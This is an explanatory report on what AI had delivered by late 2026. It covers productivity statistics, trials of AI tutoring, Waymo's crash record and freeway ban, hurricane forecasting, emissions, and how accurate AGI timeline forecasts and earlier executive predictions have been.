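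Output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since 2019, up from 1.5% before, which has left it about 5% above the old trend. Jason Furman, who advised President Obama on the economy, told Yicai that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of that 5%. He expects AI to help lift productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejects Silicon Valley's hopes of 10%.

Several groups of researchers have looked for AI's share of the productivity improvement and found little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June. Çakır Melek and Miller compared industries in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026). Productivity grew about two percentage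 points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher. But AI use explained only about 3% of the differences in how much each industry added to the national improvement. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information industry, which uses AI far more.

Explanations other than AI fit the rise in output per hour at least as well. Firms that had kept spare staff during the pandemic later let them go, which raises output per hour without any new technology. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* adds that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is low. This raises the average even though no one has become more productive.

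Britain's productivity figures may not be precise enough to show AI's effect. Output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter than a year before, but the Office for National Statistics had just changed how it measures hours. News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026) reports that the new method raises average growth between 1997 and 2024 from 1.1% to 1.3% a year. That 0.2-point revision is as large as the whole effect that most private-sector economists expect from AI.

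### Is the growth late, or is it not coming?

Optimists think firms are slow to adopt AI and the statistics miss the early gains. When a firm moves ten of its hundred staff onto rebuilding its systems around AI, it produces less for the same hours. Statisticians record a fall in productivity because they don't count most of the new system as output. The gain appears later, when the ten go back to their usual work with better tools. Economists call this dip and recovery the J-curve. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have already worked out how to use AI well, while most barely use it and some are still in the dip.

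The 1990s are the best precedent for optimists about AI and productivity. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) describes how labour productivity pulled ahead of total factor productivity (TFP) from mid-1996, when firms were buying computers but the full benefits had not yet shown up in the data. The same gap has opened since 2022. The bank's model gives a 57% chance that the economy has entered a period of high growth when it uses labour productivity, and 21% when it uses TFP. It would have given similarly mixed results in 1996 and 1997, when a boom was under way.

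Pessimists think time saved on tasks mostly doesn't add up to growth. In one large American survey from 2024, people who used generative AI saved 5% to 6% of their working hours, or an average of about seven minutes a day across all workers. Few people can turn seven minutes into extra output. Slow tasks such as code review also limit the total gain, as in the weak-links model. People also use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done, so some of the apparent savings aren't real.

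Optimists and sceptics can both explain why the effects are small now, so later data will have to decide between them. If the J-curve is the reason, TFP should accelerate within a few years and the gains should spread beyond a handful of industries. If that hasn't happened by about 2030, the J-curve explanation will be much harder to believe. So far there is little evidence for the optimists' view. American TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment, grew by 0.07% in the year to March 2026. Labour productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to September 2026, down from 2.8% in 2025, although agents improved enormously in between. In the optimists' favour, nearly all the careful studies of workers and firms cover the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about agents that can do a day's work.

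In February 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the government's finances, included a productivity gain from AI in its main forecast for the first time. Philip Luck, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks the office has mistaken a post-pandemic adjustment for an AI boom, according to 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026). Each tenth of a percentage point in annual productivity growth changes federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years, so growth half a point below the forecast would add about $1.5 trillion.

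## What has AI delivered so far in schools, transport and climate?

National statistics are too coarse to show most of what AI does for people. Researchers can measure its effects more directly in schools, by testing pupils, and on the roads, by counting crashes. In climate work, they can check a weather forecast within days, but the promised emissions cuts are still mostly estimates.

### The promise of a tutor for every child

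The usual promise for schools is that AI will give every child a personal tutor. It goes back to a problem that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom posed in 1984. He reported that the average pupil with a one-to-one tutor did about two standard deviations better than the average pupil in an ordinary class, or better than about 98% of that class. Few families can pay for a tutor, so Bloom asked how to get the same benefit cheaply.

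Researchers compare results from different tests using the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. Later studies of human tutoring found much smaller gains than Bloom's. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites an average gain of 0.29 SD from structured tutoring programmes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. That is large for education, where the median effect across 747 trials of all kinds was 0.10 SD. An AI that matched a human tutor would therefore be valuable, but it would not produce the gains Bloom reported.

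### Better practice and worse exams

The best-known warning about AI in schools comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), which reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Over four maths sessions, some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, others used a version that gave teacher-written hints but not the full solution, and a third group had no AI.

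Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% better. Everyone then sat an exam without AI. Pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version almost eliminated this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than pupils who had practised without AI.

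Practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look like a great success. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use these tools as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use them well. Adults may have the same problem. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI did substantially worse on a later test taken without AI.

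### Trials in which students learned more

The clearest recent gain in schools comes from England. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that pupils take at about 16. Pupils aged roughly 13 to 15 spent half an hour a week for four weeks either using Medly or revising in a way they chose themselves. Medly set them exam questions, marked their written answers against the exam board's criteria and adjusted the difficulty. On a 35-mark test, Medly users averaged 13.95 and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations.

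Two and a half marks is a good result for about two hours of work, especially since some of the other pupils were also using digital revision tools. But the researchers call the result preliminary. Of the 929 pupils who started, only 644 took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. If weaker pupils were more likely to drop out, this could have distorted the comparison. The test also closely resembled Medly's exercises, and a broader science test might have shown a smaller effect.

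Contractor and Reyes tested an ordinary chatbot on 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored 0.28 SD higher. A week later the lead was 0.21 SD, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. Some students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules in the first test, and excluding them cuts the first gain to 0.15 SD.

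*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial of 2026, compared AI tutors with human tutors. Its 2,383 participants, mostly students aged 18 to 23, either had an hour of help with questions like those in the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study, or watched unrelated videos. The help came from one of 13 AI tutors by text or from a human tutor by video. Those with an AI tutor gained about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or roughly two extra correct answers out of 27. Those with a human tutor did 0.58 points better than those with an AI tutor, well inside the margin the researchers had set for calling the two equal. The two were clearly equivalent in the mathematical section, but the evidence for the verbal section was too weak to tell.

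The cheapest of these AI tutors cost about seven cents a session to run, compared with $75 an hour for a human tutor. That excludes the cost of building a product around the model and supervising the children who use it. Handshake AI, the company behind the study, works in the AI industry, but it has published the data so that others can check the analysis.

| Trial | Learners | Time with AI | Result on a test without AI |
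|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils in the whole trial | Four sessions | 17% worse than pupils without AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot with hints | Same trial | Four sessions | About the same as pupils without AI |
| Harrison and colleagues | 644 English pupils who finished | Half an hour a week for four weeks | 0.33 SD better than usual revision |
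| Contractor and Reyes | 211 US undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | 0.28 SD better at once, 0.21 SD after a week |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 people, mostly students | One hour | About 6 points better than no tutoring, similar to a human tutor |

### What separates the good results from the bad ones

How much students learn with AI depends largely on whether they still do the thinking. Medly's users had to write their own answers before they got a mark, whereas the Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot could ask for the solution and copy it. Because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the two versions of the chatbot, their trial is strong evidence that withholding the answer matters.

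The American undergraduates also had an ordinary chatbot, but most chose to use it as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and most of the rest did both. Students who had AI do the work wrote essays that scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. This comparison is suggestive at best, because this group probably had only about seven people, and they had chosen to work that way.

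Incentives may explain why so few delegated. The undergraduates knew they would be tested and that their payment depended on how they did, while a teenager with maths homework is often just trying to finish it. The undergraduates also had a fixed amount of time, so they couldn't use AI to stop early. If a chatbot helped a pupil learn 20% more per minute but the pupil finished in half the time, the pupil would learn 40% less. FutureEd describes growing evidence that pupils use AI to skip the mental work, including the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*.

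A school that wants the benefits should therefore choose a tool that gives hints and marks pupils' own attempts, and should test pupils without it. The tool isn't enough on its own, because some English teachers reported that pupils differed in how willing they were to reason through a problem when they could look for a quick answer. Current models rarely make the maths mistakes that GPT-4 made, so a newer tutor should explain better, but a newer chatbot is also better at doing a pupil's homework.

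Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier trials and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. AI tutoring probably helps learners who use it properly. There is much less evidence for what companies usually promise, a tutor that every child uses for years. The trials in the table lasted from half an hour to four weeks. Khanmigo, from the education charity Khan Academy, is perhaps the most prominent AI tutor, yet *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) found very few extensive evaluations of such products.

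### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It says they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% lower. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

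Waymo's analysts adjusted the human crash rate to compare it fairly with that of Waymo's cars. They raised it because American police never hear about 32% of the injury crashes that human drivers have, whereas Waymo must report all of its own to the federal safety regulator. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer. The analysts also adjusted the human rate to match the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

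Waymo has an interest in the result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar one. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicate reports and crashes too minor for a human driver to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

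The IIHS study rests on only 64 driverless crashes, so its figures for single cities are rough. They range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The study's mileage figures also came from Waymo. Other driverless companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's record doesn't show how safe they are.

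Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes two more limits. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, and slower crashes do less harm. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so an alert, sober driver would be harder to beat. For a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, though, the average driver is the relevant comparison, because the taxis would share the road with those drivers or replace them.

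Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's fatality rate with that of human drivers yet. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so they would have only about three over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven.

### The freeway ban

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure applies only to city streets. Freeway rides for the public began in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, then recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall was needed because a car could fail to recognise a construction zone, or could drive into one at speed because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

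On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It still runs on city streets and says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

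Later that month Waymo recalled about 4,500 cars, after 11 had driven into closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three of those incidents came on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its cars' permitted driving areas to avoid closures. The cars rely on detailed maps prepared in advance, and a new lane closure can make those maps wrong overnight.

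These failures are consistent with the low crash rate, but an average doesn't show them. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the drivers behind may still get it right. Waymo's cars share software, so when one makes a mistake, the next is likely to make it too, and three of them entered the same closure. California's regulator also noted that the cars failed in November after Waymo had tried to fix the problem in the spring. A company's cars can therefore have an excellent safety record over hundreds of millions of miles and still not be ready for a new kind of road.

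### Why Waymo is weak evidence about AGI

Waymo's cars run on specialised AI that took more than a decade to build. Google started the project in 2009, and the public could take driverless rides in Phoenix from 2020, later than many in the industry had promised. Freeway rides followed in 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

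Waymo's engineers spent those years on one task, mapping cities and collecting experience on their streets. Its cars are classed as Level 4, so they need no human supervision but work only in certain places and conditions. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, don't exist yet. Waymo's results are good evidence that driverless cars can make city streets safer, but poor evidence that a general-purpose system will soon drive, teach and do research equally well.

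The benefit is also still small. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In the places and years that IIHS studied, people drove about 222 billion miles, more than 4,000 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars went.

### Better hurricane forecasts

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published results in Nature for its AI weather model, WeatherNext. The model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain the researchers compare to roughly a decade of ordinary progress in meteorology. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

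Conventional forecasting programs use current measurements and the equations of physics to calculate what the air will do next. Google DeepMind's model learned patterns from records of past weather and storms. Weather suits this approach because forecasters have decades of data.

The evidence from live use is good too. TechSpot (2025) reports that the model decisively outperformed physics-based models in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that during Hurricane Erin that year, it did best at 72 hours or less, while forecasters care most about the three to five days before a storm, when officials order evacuations. Google DeepMind's August 2026 comparison covers three-day forecasts, so it doesn't settle how well the model does four or five days ahead.

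More accurate disaster forecasting is one of the best-supported benefits on any of the lists, and it also comes from specialised AI. The gain in accuracy is easier to establish than the number of lives saved, which depends on whether officials use an extra day of warning to order an evacuation and whether residents have transport and somewhere to go.

### What AI might do for emissions

Better weather forecasts help people survive storms but don't slow global warming. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated that broad use of existing AI tools could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5%, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The tools include software that helps power grids handle wind and solar energy, makes buildings and factories more efficient, and detects methane leaks.

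The estimate assumes that people adopt the tools widely, which they haven't yet done. In the IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. If such barriers fall, energy savings could reach 3% of the world's final energy use by 2035, according to the update.

AI also uses energy. The electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, but people are using far more AI, and for tasks that need more energy, such as making videos. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity use. These figures cover all data centres, including those not used for AI. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035.

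An earlier set of slides, IEA (2025), gives a higher possible figure of 500 million tonnes, or 1.5% of energy emissions. The world would then have to achieve about 30% of the possible 5% saving just to cancel out the data centres' emissions, compared with about a fifth at 350 million tonnes. Either share is plausible, so AI could well reduce emissions overall, but it could also raise them if data centres keep growing and grid operators and factories are slow to adopt the tools. In May 2026, Eco-Business ran an article on this second possibility, headlined *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

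Economic growth could also use up the savings. The IEA's update estimates that if AI makes the world richer, the extra activity could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, a range that includes the possible 3% saving. The two figures measure energy slightly differently, so they can be compared only roughly, but a company that advertises both economic growth and energy savings from AI should include both in the same calculation.

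Outsiders can't easily check technology companies' claims about their own effects. The IEA wants AI companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a shareholder resolution that asked Alphabet to explain whether and how it would meet its 2030 climate goals while building so many data centres.

### Does the climate need more intelligence?

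Sam Altman has claimed that OpenAI's technology will solve climate change, according to Mocle, and Eric Schmidt has made a similar claim about AGI. Mocle, who works for a nonprofit that campaigns for corporate accountability, replies that climate change is a problem of political will and resources, and that people often already know the solution. Governments could approve power lines sooner or tax carbon without AI.

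Suppose panels make up a third of the cost of a solar farm, and land, labour, the grid connection and finance make up the rest. If AI made the panels free, the cost would fall by only a third. A local council could still refuse planning permission, and the farm might still wait years to be connected to the grid.

Amodei answers this objection in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts that social factors matter, but expects AI-assisted research to make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many of the objections to it disappear. Politicians find it easier to support clean energy when it lowers bills. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports the IEA's view that AI could speed up innovation in solar power and energy storage. The IEA also notes that software can get more out of existing power lines, which partly makes up for slow and expensive grid expansion.

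Mocle's argument is strongest for electricity, where solar and wind power are already cheap in many places but permits and grid connections hold them back. Amodei's argument is strongest for steel, cement and long flights, where clean methods are still expensive and cheaper ones would change what governments and firms are willing to do. Even there, somebody has to build the new plants, and owners may be reluctant to close old ones that still make money.

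Neither argument justifies Schmidt's advice not to worry about AI's emissions in the meantime, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. If data centres emitted 350 million tonnes a year for ten years before AGI arrived, AGI would have another 3.5 billion tonnes to deal with. Schmidt's claim doesn't include a date for its arrival.

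## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how accurate have such forecasts been?

Schmidt gave no date for AGI, but many other people have. Their dates run from 2026 to 2050, and answers to one survey question gave 2116. Forecasters often mean different things by AGI, and they disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. In the past, forecasters mostly expected AI to take longer than it did to manage tasks that a computer can check, while executives and researchers often promised changes to jobs and roads years too early.

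### What each date refers to

Executives usually give their dates for AGI in speeches and interviews. According to NDTV, Hassabis said after Google's 2026 developer conference that he expected AGI in 2029 or 2030. Altman had said in February that it could come as early as 2028. Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Other forecasters publish their definitions and methods. One is the AI Futures Project, the research group that released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

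An AGI question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, requires a system to pass exams, write code, pass as human in a two-hour conversation and assemble a model car. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

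| Forecaster | Forecast made | What the date is for | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly 2026 |
| Altman | February 2026 | AGI | Possibly 2028 |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | 2029 or 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
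| Metaculus | December 2024 | The exams, code, conversation and model car | 2031 (median) |
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (median) |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April to May 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Experts on the panel | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050 (median) |

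The panel's definition of AGI is strict. The system must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It can't cost more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. An AI that outperformed nearly every lawyer and programmer but only the average accountant would not meet this definition.

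The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert put the chance of that at 80% and, assuming it happens, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. These estimates imply that AGI probably won't exist by 2050, so a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading.

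The question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so each forecaster was predicting other forecasters' opinions. An expert who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040 might answer 2045 if she expects her colleagues to take five years to accept it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* objected that it had reported an earlier question of this type as an ordinary forecast.

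### Does the definition or the forecaster matter more?

Small changes in a question's wording can move the forecast date by decades. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year difference suggests that many researchers don't have a settled forecast and that their answers depend partly on how the question is worded.

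Forecasts also depend on who makes them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked all its participants when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Different definitions can't explain the largest disagreement. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI that outperforms the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher standard than the panel's 90th percentile, though without a cost limit, so it should be reached later. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of reaching the easier target by 2039.

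Most of that gap is a disagreement about whether AI will take over AI research and then improve much faster, as Lifland and colleagues expect. They also assume that companies will go as fast as they can, which might be wrong. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The panel also answered before METR published its November findings on Anthropic, which shortened many people's timelines.

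Anthropic's staff and the American public disagree in a similar way. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reported that 91% of staff respondents expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Both groups answered in August and largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about the pace of progress.

Anthropic's employees have an advantage as forecasters because they can use models that the public hasn't seen. But they also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will soon be very powerful, and many probably own shares in it. The 91% figure is good evidence of what insiders sincerely believe, but it doesn't mean the discovery is 91% likely.

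### Reading a date off a trend line

Many forecasts with short timelines start from a measured trend. The forecaster chooses a measure that has grown steadily, such as METR's time horizon, decides what level would count as the milestone, and calculates when the trend will get there. If the measure doubles every d months, the wait is:

months = d × log₂(target ÷ current level)

In May 2026 METR gave Anthropic's Mythos model an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon AI needs to fully replace a company's programmers from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The table shows when the horizon would reach each of these lengths, starting from May 2026, if it doubles every four months, as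 he estimated in April 2026, or every seven, as METR found in 2025. A year of work is 2,000 hours.

| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year of work | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three years of work | January 2030 | September 2032 |

The four dates differ by more than three years, although they all use the same measurement and formula. The choice of target makes less difference than the doubling time, because tripling the target adds only about 1.6 doublings. In April, Kokotajlo's own median for this milestone was mid-2028, earlier than any date in the table, because he expects the doublings to get faster.

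Choosing the target is still a serious problem. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. In August the group therefore gave most weight to a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated this factor at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. If AI can replace programmers once the factor reaches 20, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

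With that method, the uncertainty is in the starting point, today's speed-up. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's estimates from its second programmer trial, as a lower bound. Starting there gives a forecast of spring 2030, while starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives September 2027. Self-reported speed-ups have been wrong before, as in METR's first trial.

A trend also describes only the tasks that researchers can measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Naam makes the stronger objection that influential forecasts imply agents will be doing years of human work on their own by next year, far beyond what companies'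 internal records show.

The measurements are getting harder to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that building 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and timing two people on each would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars. If nobody pays for such tests, forecasters will have to extend trends from older and rougher data when their forecasts matter most.

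Extrapolation could also underestimate progress. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, argues in her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that very long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks. A team almost always splits up a year-long software project, for example. If agents could reliably do two weeks of work and keep good records, a group of them might make progress on projects of almost any length, and the time horizon would rise suddenly. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, since splitting up a six-month project well might take two months.

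### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They call the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

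Their main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

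METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than doing research alone. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae (2026). If each researcher really did 12 times as much and the models improved only twice as fast, something other than researchers' time would have to be limiting progress.

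Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must trust METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a road map. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and depends on companies for access.

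METR's criticism of Anthropic is a reason to trust METR. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a speed-up above 2 plausible in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In this case, the public statement understated the pace.

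The result surprised many forecasters, including some who expected AGI soon. Three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The AI newsletter thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration either.

If the doubled pace lasts, AGI could arrive much sooner. Suppose the panel's median of 2050 assumed progress at the old rate. The remaining 24 years of progress would take 12 years at twice the speed, which gives 2038. METR's low figure of 1.3 times the old speed gives about 2045, and 3 times gives 2034. These dates assume that AGI needs more of the same kind of progress, which is doubtful because the index covers well-specified tasks and METR says the link to broader abilities is uncertain. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but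 it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

### Promises that came too early

Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving project, said in a 2015 talk that his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making that unnecessary. That would have been late 2019, and driverless cars still work only in certain cities. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. For comparison, Waymo's recall in November 2026 covered about 4,500 cars.

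Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, which also did not happen. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may prove right about reading images, but hospitals still needed radiologists for their other work.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Companies sold agents in 2025, and programmers used them widely. But that October the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, and most executives surveyed had seen no effect on their firm's productivity. Agents improved enormously in 2026, so Altman may have been right about what was coming but a year or two early. Because he wrote "may," no outcome could have proved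 the sentence false.

Musk said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years", according to NDTV. The two-year deadline passed in 2026. By then, AI had proved theorems that no person could, but OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. An AI smarter than every human would do better at ordinary work like this.

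Some outside experts, like executives, have expected too much too soon. Before METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers, they predicted that AI would cut the time tasks took by 38% to 39%, according to METR's summary on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

### Amodei and 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in 12 months it might be writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how the parts should fit together. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

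He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code that anyone writes, he was wrong. Even companies that make AI reported shares below 90%. In April 2025 Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, said software wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects, and Google reported well over 30%. Reaching 90% by September would have required most of the world's programmers to change how they worked in one summer.

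If Amodei meant Anthropic, he was nearly right. In October 2025, a month after the first deadline, he said AI was already writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, though not all. The first company-wide figure in a formal document came a year later, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported at the time. Anthropic may have passed 90% well before then, but six months after Amodei's second deadline it hadn't yet claimed that AI wrote "essentially all" of its code.

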